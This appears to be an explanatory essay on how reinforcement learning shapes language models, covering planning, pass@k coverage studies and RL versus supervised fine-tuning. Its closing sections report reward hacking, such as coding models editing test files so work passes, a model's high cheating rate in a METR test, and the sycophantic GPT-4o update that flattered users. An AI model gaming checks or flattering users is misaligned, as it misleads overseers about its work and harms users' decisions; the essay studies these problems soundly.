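If $e^R$ is 6 for "an accountant", 3 for "a bookkeeper" and 1 for "a clerk", then "an" gets a raw score of log 6 and "a" gets log(3 + 1), or log 4. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. In RL theory, each raw score is a soft value, which measures how good the possible futures are after a choice.

The best policy under a KL penalty is itself an energy-based model, as Blondel and colleagues note, so its next-token scores also sum over possible continuations. Lookahead is useful in both kinds of training, but pre-training weights each continuation by how often people write it, while RL also takes its reward into account.

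The work needed to compute the sum directly grows exponentially with the length of the response. Training on examples avoids this because the next-token model that best fits the examples matches the best whole-response model. But the proof assumes that the model can be any function, so, like the chain rule, it does not guarantee that training a real network will find the right weights.

### The star-graph experiment

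*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task on which next-token training fails to teach a model to plan ahead. The model reads a list of connections between numbered points, or nodes. Several separate paths lead out from a start node, like the arms of a star, and the model has to write out the only one that ends at the goal.

Suppose the start is 12, the goal is 45, and the three paths are 12–7–30–45, 12–88–3–61 and 12–54–19–26. The connections come in random order, so the model can't copy a path from the list. During next-token training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted something else. This practice, called teacher forcing, reveals most of the answer.

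| Node to predict | Correct nodes the model already sees | Simple rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | None, because three connections leave 12 |
| 30 | 12, 7 | Find the connection that leaves 7 |
| 45 | 12, 7, 30 | Find the connection that leaves 30 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once a model has learned the rule, it can learn to plan only from the first choice. To get that choice right, the network has to trace the path back from the goal internally, and a single wrong step leads to the wrong node. If there were four candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of the $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations would give the right node. A combination with four correct steps would do no better than one with none, so the loss would not reflect partial progress.

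Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, a pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs until it fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of paths, or roughly 50% with two paths, 20% with five and 10% with ten. Guessing the first node and then following the connections would give the same accuracy. When the researchers placed the models on a random path, the models nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

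Even the models trained from scratch learned the task when they were trained to write the path backwards, from goal to start. Only one connection leads into each node, so this direction requires no planning. In another variant, Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct earlier nodes and trained the models to predict the whole path at once. The models usually could not fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. In the case the researchers tracked node by node, the model learned the later nodes first, as it would if it were working back from the goal.

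This failure is compatible with the argument about summing over futures, because a perfect next-token predictor would choose the right first node, but ordinary training did not produce one. The experiment shows that next-token training can fail to produce the lookahead that its objective favours, but not that it always fails. The graphs also lack the partial hints that ordinary text is full of.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also narrowed the conclusion. It found that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings, and attributed part of the difficulty to how the task is represented. Other researchers have looked for better training methods, as in *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) and the "latent lookahead" training of *Thinking into the Future* (2026).

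RL on the answers alone would probably not help much. With five paths, a model that guesses would earn a reward in about one rollout in five, and the reward would show only whether the first node was right, information that next-token training already supplied. RL could help more if the model may write before it answers, because the model can then trace the path backwards in its chain of thought, one easy step at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly describe the reversed path as a chain of thought that their training data left out.

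### Planning a rhyme

Writing a rhyming couplet poses a similar problem, since the second line has to end in a rhyme and the words before it have to lead there. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. They broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable things such as a word or a sound, and traced which features influenced which others.

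Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so this case meets both conditions for planning.

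The researchers then inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line about moonlight that would normally have led to "night", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, they tried the intervention at different positions, and it worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their tools missed some.

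Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku after its post-training, so the experiment is good evidence that a finished chatbot can plan, but it can't show whether the model learned to plan from pre-training alone.

Other models can write a rhyme without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to a much smaller model, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its features for "habit" had no effect until the last word. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

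### Base models compared with instruction-tuned ones

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version tests more directly where planning comes from. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both versions where developers had released them. They measured the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and lines with another, such as "pain". They then added this difference at one position near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

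To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. All the models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the remaining text showed that it came from a poem. The wording of the second line must therefore have set up the rhyme. Instruction-tuned models rhymed better than base models and generally scored higher on planning, but the base models also planned.

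In two of the larger models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, the intervention also worked well at the line break, the position that mattered in Claude. It worked there in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so this form of planning does not require instruction tuning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise links the formation of such planning sites to a model's scale and architecture.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The smallest model always wrote "a" in sentences like the one about financial records, while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. When they changed the rhyme features of the larger models in couplets, the models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new wording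 of the line didn't make that rhyme easier to reach than the old wording did, so they found forward planning but little backward planning.

The studies disagree about couplets partly because they used different tests. Maar and colleagues checked whether a line by itself led to its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the intervention on while comparing the old and new wording, and a strong push towards the rhyme might hide a small contribution from the wording. Both studies found that planning increases with model size.

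Hanna and Ameisen also compared base and instruction-tuned models on their grammar tasks. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", but the instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the first task resembles pre-training text, whereas the second involves mathematics, which instruction tuning emphasises.

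Nainani and colleagues found a clearer difference in programming. They chose 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve and were able to classify its method on 24 of them. It planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been randomly distributed among the 24 tasks, all six would have been in the planned group only about 1.3% of the time. But the planned tasks may have been harder, and the instruction-tuned model was certain to get a perfect score because the researchers chose tasks it could solve.

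They then examined how the base model failed. One task asked for a function to compute tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. As the instruction-tuned model wrote the first bracket of the formula, it was already planning the "2" in $(n+2)$. The base model had the same plan, but it also had a competing plan for a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the competing plan, the base model wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

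These comparisons suggest that planning inside the network more likely comes from pre-training. They are weaker evidence about RL, because instruction-tuned models have usually had SFT as well and none of the studies separated the two. Some recent base models have also been trained on worked reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen give a reason to expect RL to have an effect. If a model wrongly favours "a" before "accountant" during pre-training, teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word. In RL, the model has to continue from its own mistake, which may put more pressure on it to plan. Testing this would require comparing the same model immediately before and after RL.

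### Reasoning that models do not write down

Solving problems without writing out any steps is a related ability. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that this ability improves as base-model perplexity falls, and that RL can increase a model's control over its written chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with what the fine-tuned models can do without a chain of thought.

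A correlation across models can't show that better prediction is the only cause, because newer models also tend to differ in architecture and later training. Solving a problem internally differs from planning later words, but both depend on intermediate results that the network computes without writing them out. The evidence on both points mainly to pre-training.

### What reinforcement learning adds to written planning

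A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Maar and colleagues cite the argument that a system with this limit cannot do principled reasoning on its own. A chain of thought loosens the limit, because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. RL seems to have a much larger effect on this written reasoning than on planning inside the network.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI got its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023, from a project called RLSlow. He describes this training as "unlocking" pre-trained models' ability to form their own chains of thought, which implies that they already had it in some form. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during RL and that the model increasingly went back to check and correct earlier steps. R1-Zero was trained without SFT, so RL must have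 made these habits more common, although its base model may already have shown them occasionally.

Checking is valuable in long solutions because small errors add up. Bachmann and Nagarajan use the example of a model with a 1% chance of error at each of 200 steps. Suppose the model can also find and repair some of its errors:

| Share of errors repaired | Remaining error rate per step | Chance that all 200 steps end up correct |
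|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% |
| Half | 0.5% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 82% |

A reward for the final answer therefore favours checking and backtracking, even if nobody rewards them directly. Next-token prediction favours them only as far as they appear in the training text, and published solutions usually leave out the author's failed attempts. In the parity study, the same kind of reward made responses longer. But a model that reasons for longer does not necessarily look further ahead. In a study of chess, RL widened a model's search more than it deepened it.

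Part of the benefit may come from practice on the model's own text rather than from the reward. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that teacher forcing never teaches a model to handle errors that compound as it writes, whereas RLVR does teach this because it trains on rollouts. Their method also has the model generate text, but trains it to match statistical features of reference answers, without a reward or checker. In their experiments, it was as accurate as RLVR and also improved perplexity. If that result holds more widely, a model could learn to recover from its own mistakes without being trained to maximise a reward.

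## Does reinforcement learning add solutions the model could not reach before?

If RL only sharpens a model, moving probability towards responses the starting model already favoured, then the starting model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this by comparing pass@k at large $k$ before and after training.

### More attempts for the starting model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled many answers from each model before and after RL with a pass-or-fail reward, using temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. For mathematics, they started from base models, mainly Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school problems to competition problems.

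With a single attempt, the RL-trained models did better. As the number of attempts $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. Results in programming and visual reasoning followed the same pattern.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Switching between six RL algorithms made little difference. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty should preserve variety.

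Lower entropy explains only part of the loss of coverage. It can reduce coverage because a model that repeats itself gains little from extra attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, a method called distillation. This model beat its base model at every $k$. A network of that size could therefore have more ability than its base model, but RL on the same base model had not produced that extra ability.

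In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained for longer and reached a different conclusion. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that prolonged RL can broaden coverage, mostly on tasks where the starting model's coverage is low. But longer training doesn't always help. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), Nguyen, La and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, and pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling.

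### Ability or lucky guesses

A model that gets hundreds of attempts will sometimes be right by luck. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would give a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1024 of 64%.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On a set of school problems, the base model had 25 such problems, and at least one chain of thought was correct for 24 of them. On AIME, the same was true for five out of six, after they left out an ambiguous case. The RL-trained model did about as well, with 23 of 25 and four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck. The base models' extra coverage therefore seems mostly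 real, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the RL model's solutions are already among those the base model would write. Their evidence is that the base model gives these solutions a perplexity as low as that of its own more typical responses. However, they tested only two problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so a few very unlikely tokens can have little effect on it. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token response each become 100 times less likely, the whole response becomes $10^{20}$ times less likely, but its perplexity rises by less than 5%.

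Pass@k avoids that issue because it counts actual successes. But at $k = 1{,}024$, a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 200 scores nearly as high as one that always solves it.

### Combining skills

Public benchmarks may also be poor tests of new abilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, point out that base models have probably seen similar problems and can already solve most of them when given many attempts, so they have little left to learn from RL. They also argue that a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide a new skill, an effect they call the "reranking illusion".

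Researchers built a task that no base model could already know. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, gave them meaningless names, and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each one does. One function removes adjacent repeated characters, and another puts each character in angle quotation marks. Removing the repeats first turns "aab" into «a»«b», but adding the quotation marks first produces «a»«a»«b», so a model has to apply the functions in the right order.

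RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If errors were independent, a model that could chain functions would get three in a row right about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), but the actual figure was close to zero. After RL on pairs of functions, accuracy on functions not used in this stage rose from 5% to about 30% for chains of three and from 1% to 15% for chains of four. The reward was pass or fail, and the model saw no worked examples of chaining during RL. Pass@k also rose substantially on difficult chains where it had been near zero.

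For comparison, Yuan and colleagues tried rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs of functions improved accuracy on chains of three by less than one percentage point. The skill learned through RL also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. A model that could already do the single steps of Countdown reached 35% on longer problems without training on any combinations of those steps.

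*OMEGA* (2025) reports less success in mathematics. RL made models good at separate skills, but they mostly failed at problems that required two skills together, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. The failure to combine skills is consistent with the single-function result, because neither set of training problems required combining anything. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks for this reason, and finds that doing so also improves the separate skills.

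*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues. It used RL to train models on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. RL helped a great deal if the earlier SFT data included some chains of two, but otherwise gave no improvement, even though the model knew every separate step. Yuan and colleagues began RL with pairs, which may explain the difference. A model that has never chained two steps will almost never complete four, so RL on longer chains has almost no successes to reinforce.

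The shape of a solution matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents Countdown solutions as trees, in which each branch is a smaller calculation. After RL, models solved problems with more numbers and used tree shapes they had not seen in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones.

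### Shortcuts that were not in the training data

To show that RL has produced something new, researchers need to know everything the model saw before RL. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled this by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings, such as a rule that turns "dff" into "b". The training examples applied one rule at a time. During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol, and the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

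The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary solution to a hard problem, so it needed shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". After enough RL, the model went from "bae" to "a" in a single step. It also learned to apply two unrelated rules at once. Its training data contained no such steps, and a program could check whether each one was valid.

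The table shows how the model did before RL, with 16 test problems at each level.

| Difficulty | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1024 before RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

Before RL, the model failed all 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels. If every problem there had the same success rate, that rate was probably below 1 in 10,000. After RL, the model found solutions at these levels within 16 attempts.

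RL first made the model better at single rules. Shortcuts began to spread around training step 5,000, and by about training step 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. If training had stopped at step 3,000, the result would have looked like sharpening.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled. It also produced plenty of shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by how GRPO treats a feature of a response, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ responses to a problem succeed, and that the feature appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures. Adding up the advantages gives a push on the feature proportional to

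$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose four responses in a group of eight succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures. GRPO gives the shortcut a push of 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, which makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures, so it trains the model to copy the shortcut from the one correct response that used it.

The same method worked on Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model, with problems that involved simplifying logical circuits. After RL, the model found short valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 before. These experiments are good evidence that RL can build procedures absent from the training data. However, the limit on length made the shortcuts necessary, and each one combined rules the model had already learned.

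### The chess study

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for the same effects in chess, which is much richer than a set of invented rules but still lets a program verify every move. They pre-trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They wrote each move as four tokens for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as a check.

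For SFT, the researchers sampled continuations of a position from a pre-trained model and merged those with the same first moves into a tree. They wrote the tree out as a chain of thought made entirely of chess moves, followed by the correct line. The last stage was RL with GRPO, on puzzles with one best move at each step. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move and 0 otherwise.

RL raised pass@1 in every run, across all four model sizes. Pass@16 rose for the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters, but stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly for the models with 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Additional pre-training often raised pass@16 more than the same amount of compute spent on RL.

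These totals don't distinguish between several kinds of change. Shen and colleagues compared how likely the SFT and RL models were to play each legal move at each position. They estimated these probabilities by averaging over 128 chains of thought.

| What RL did | Definition | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified a correct move | The move was already in the top three and gained probability | Easy puzzles |
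| Discovered a correct move | The move started below 5%, outside the top three, and entered the top three | Hard puzzles |
| Amplified a wrong move | The correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move gained probability | Hard puzzles |

In one of the hardest puzzles, the pre-trained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves, but the correct one remained unlikely. During 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the most likely, but another wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

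Discovered moves add to coverage and amplified errors reduce it, which helps explain why pass@16 barely moved. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time, so the SFT model could already produce many of the "discovered" moves, though rarely.

### A test for uniform sharpening

Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL had done the same thing as lowering the temperature. If it had, the RL model's probability for each move $a$ in position $s$ would be a power of the SFT model's, rescaled to add up to 1:

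$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}$$

The corresponding temperature is $1/\alpha$. If we take logarithms and subtract their average at each position, the values after RL should be $\alpha$ times those before RL.

They fitted this to a model with 50 million parameters. After 750 steps of RL, the best single $\alpha$ was 1.35, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.74, so RL had made the model's choices more peaked on average. But this single $\alpha$ accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models. When each position had its own $\alpha$, the middle half of the values ranged from 1.14 to 2.81. The linear version of the test explained 56% of the variation in log-probabilities.

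Also, changing the temperature could not have brought a correct move into the top three, because temperature doesn't change the order of the moves. The result is evidence against uniform sharpening but not against the reweighting view in general, since the ideal policy under a KL penalty isn't generally the starting policy raised to a single power either.

### Wider search and better starting models

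Because the chains of thought were trees of moves, the researchers could measure how the models searched. In the two runs examined closely, RL led the models to consider more alternatives at each point, while the maximum depth stayed about the same. The candidate moves improved according to Stockfish, a strong chess program. The models also became more likely to mention the correct move and to choose the best move they had considered, but they still had difficulty with lines of more than five moves.

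How well a model played after RL depended heavily on its pre-training. Shen and colleagues summarise 36 combinations of pre-training and RL in one formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R$ is pass@1 after RL, $L$ is the pre-training loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens, and $C$ is the amount of compute used for RL. The function $f$ gives $R$ at a chosen reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the gain in $R$ from each tenfold increase in $C$. Models with lower pre-training loss had higher pass@1 after RL, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.99 at $C_{\text{ref}}$. Models with more pre-training data also improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed both patterns in mathematics.

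The formula describes a middle stretch of training, before results level off, so it does not imply that RL can keep improving a model forever. It also does not imply that RL is unimportant, since the best share of the total budget for RL rose as the budget grew, from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter model.

### Fewer routes, and some unfamiliar ones

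Cheng and colleagues found that coverage grew in some cases and shrank in others when they trained larger language models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps of GRPO. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics, as Yue and colleagues also found.

The results differed on BoxNet, a planning task on which the starting models rarely succeeded. Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, although its pass@1 fell. The choice of training problems also affected coverage. On a set of programming contests, Qwen's coverage changed in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the opposite direction after the researchers added 5,000 programming problems.

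Cheng and colleagues then compared the routes Qwen took to its answers, where a route is the main idea of a solution, such as searching every possibility or deriving a formula. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from the model before and after RL, and used a language model to sort the responses by route. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 487 of the 3,840 responses after RL (12.7%) used a route that did not appear among the 16 base responses to the same question.

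That 12.7% does not measure new ideas, because a sample of only 16 responses can miss routes the base model already takes. A route it takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them. A hypothetical base model that takes one route 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each would use an average of 3.24 different routes in 16 responses, the same as Qwen's figure. If it wrote another 16 with no training in between, about 8.8% of them would use a route missing from the first batch. Comparing two batches from the real base model would show how much of the 12.7% comes from chance alone.

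Some individual questions give stronger evidence of change. One programming problem asked for the places where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 base model responses compared the places pair by pair, while 11 of the 16 RL model responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. A difference this large is very unlikely to come from chance in sampling. But the base model could still use binary search up to 17% of the time and produce none in 16 responses, so RL may have made a fairly rare method common.

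### Swapping a few tokens

RL may move a model to a different route by changing its predictions at only a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two RL-trained versions, SimpleRL and DAPO. The probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the probabilities at far more positions.

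To test whether the remaining positions mattered, the team had one model write and used the other model's next token wherever the two disagreed strongly. The results below are for AIME 2024, and the counts exclude cases where both models chose the same token.

| Main writer | Tokens from | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
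| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 26% | about 8% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | about 8% |

Replacing a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model SimpleRL's accuracy, and a similar number of replacements removed the gain. Many replacements looked harmless to a human reader. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements rose, so no single token was decisive.

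Even where the two models' predictions differed sharply, the RL model's most probable token was usually among the base model's top three. The team concludes that RL steers the base model towards reasoning that was already accessible to it. This is well supported for single tokens but less certain for whole solutions, because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If the base model gave each of 38 replacements a probability of 30%, it would choose all of them about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Other choices might also lead to a correct answer, but the experiment doesn't show how many. It also relies on the RL model to choose which tokens to replace and what to replace them with, and RL may have taught the model exactly that.

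Even a poor reward might bring out an ability the model already has. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that rewards unrelated to correctness could improve the mathematics scores of some Qwen models. A random reward contains no information about how to solve a problem, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. Nguyen and colleagues cite the paper in support of that view, though it doesn't show that informative rewards teach nothing more. The finding is also a reason for caution about experiments that use only those models. Yuan and colleagues chose a Llama model partly because earlier work had found it a cleaner testbed.

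### Reinforcement learning before and after SFT

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual order of training causes sharpening. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. They trained some copies directly with RL on school mathematics problems, and others with SFT on the same problems before RL.

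After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised pass@1 on the school problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this early stage failed to improve. Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned solutions to these questions during SFT, so RL merely refined them, whereas without SFT the model had to find solutions for itself during RL.

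SFT does not always narrow a model. When trained on about 23 different solutions to each problem instead of one, SFT alone gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL. Combining SFT and RL signals at every step also gave a high pass@32 but lowered pass@1 somewhat. Like the distillation result, this suggests that varied examples from outside the model can add coverage that training on its own attempts does not.

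Sharpening does not appear only after SFT. Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to base models in mathematics and still saw coverage fall, as did Cheng and colleagues with Qwen3-14B-Base. Part of the disagreement may come from the number of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, and in the other experiments the base models often took the lead only with more attempts. Bansal and colleagues' small model also began with much less ability, which left more room for growth. Many recent base models have also had mid-training, so studies that apply RL "directly from a base model" may not have comparable starting points.

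### When coverage grows and when it shrinks

Pass@1024 mainly reacts to problems whose success rate crosses roughly one in a thousand. Three imaginary problems show how differently it can respond from pass@1:

| Success rate before RL | Success rate after RL | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | nearly 100% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 64% |

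A benchmark with many problems of the first kind and a few of the second will show higher pass@1 and lower coverage after reinforcement learning. This is the usual result in mathematics, where strong base models can already solve most problems within a thousand attempts, so coverage can fall much further than it can rise. On BoxNet, long function chains, and the hardest string-rewriting problems, the starting models nearly always failed, so coverage could rise much more.

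Nguyen and colleagues explain how training on one problem can damage another. After a small update on a response $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of a response $y'$ to a different problem $x'$ changes by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, K\, A$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage of $y$. The number $K$ measures how far the two responses pull the weights in the same direction. If $y$ is correct but $K$ is negative, making $y$ more likely makes $y'$ less likely, even if $y'$ is also correct. In their runs, correct answers that the base model used to give became steadily less likely, and this went together with falling pass@k.

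Problems that the model already solves frequently produce most of the successes in training, so the methods that work on them spread to other problems. A problem that needs a different method may then produce no successes, and RL can no longer restore that method. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this effect by training only on problems with low success rates and adding a term that preserved earlier correct answers. Pass@k then rose during training instead of falling.

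Cheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL favours the strategies that worked on related training problems. Coverage grows when one of these strategies also solves a test problem and the model seldom used it before, and shrinks when the test problem needs a strategy that training suppressed. Both can happen without any new strategies, so higher pass@1024 alone does not prove that RL created one. The shortcuts in the string-rewriting experiment are better evidence, because the researchers knew that the training data did not contain them.

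The successful cases also depended on easier problems that helped the model learn to solve harder ones. Training on pairs of functions prepared the Llama model for chains of four, and 60% of the string-rewriting problems used in RL had ordinary solutions that fitted the length limit. The scale of training may also matter. The runs that Cheng and colleagues studied used about 1.6 million rollouts each, compared with more than 100 million for Reflection's Beam. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger runs, better exploration and tasks with many turns might take RL beyond the limits they measured.

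## Does reinforcement learning make models pursue reward?

The coverage experiments measure what a model can do after RL, but people disagree about what, if anything, the model is aiming at. The claim that RL makes models pursue reward can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

RL makes behaviour that scored well more frequent. If a coding model's reward depends on unit tests, RL makes the kinds of code that passed the tests more frequent. In some rollouts the model may have passed by editing the test file instead of fixing the bug, and RL makes those edits more frequent too. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way the developers did not intend. A model may also form an idea of its grader, the program or model that scores its work, and act on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring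 Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

Selection follows almost directly from the policy gradient, and it works only on behaviour that the model already tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) demonstrates this with small GPT models trained from scratch on nine million puzzle games, in which the player had to decide after a failure whether to switch to another action. RL moved the models towards the best policy, increasing switching where it helped and reducing it where it did not. But when the researchers made switching rare in the training games, RL made it even rarer. These results can be explained without assuming that the models know a reward exists.

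Reward hacking can happen only if the scoring has a flaw and the model comes across it. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluator METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. Even frequent cheating is weak evidence of reward-seeking, because a model could learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" by rote, much as it learns to close a bracket. A reward-seeking model may also never hack, because if the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, it behaves just like a model that does what they intend.

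### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward had weakened the main reward's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes in the update may have contributed.

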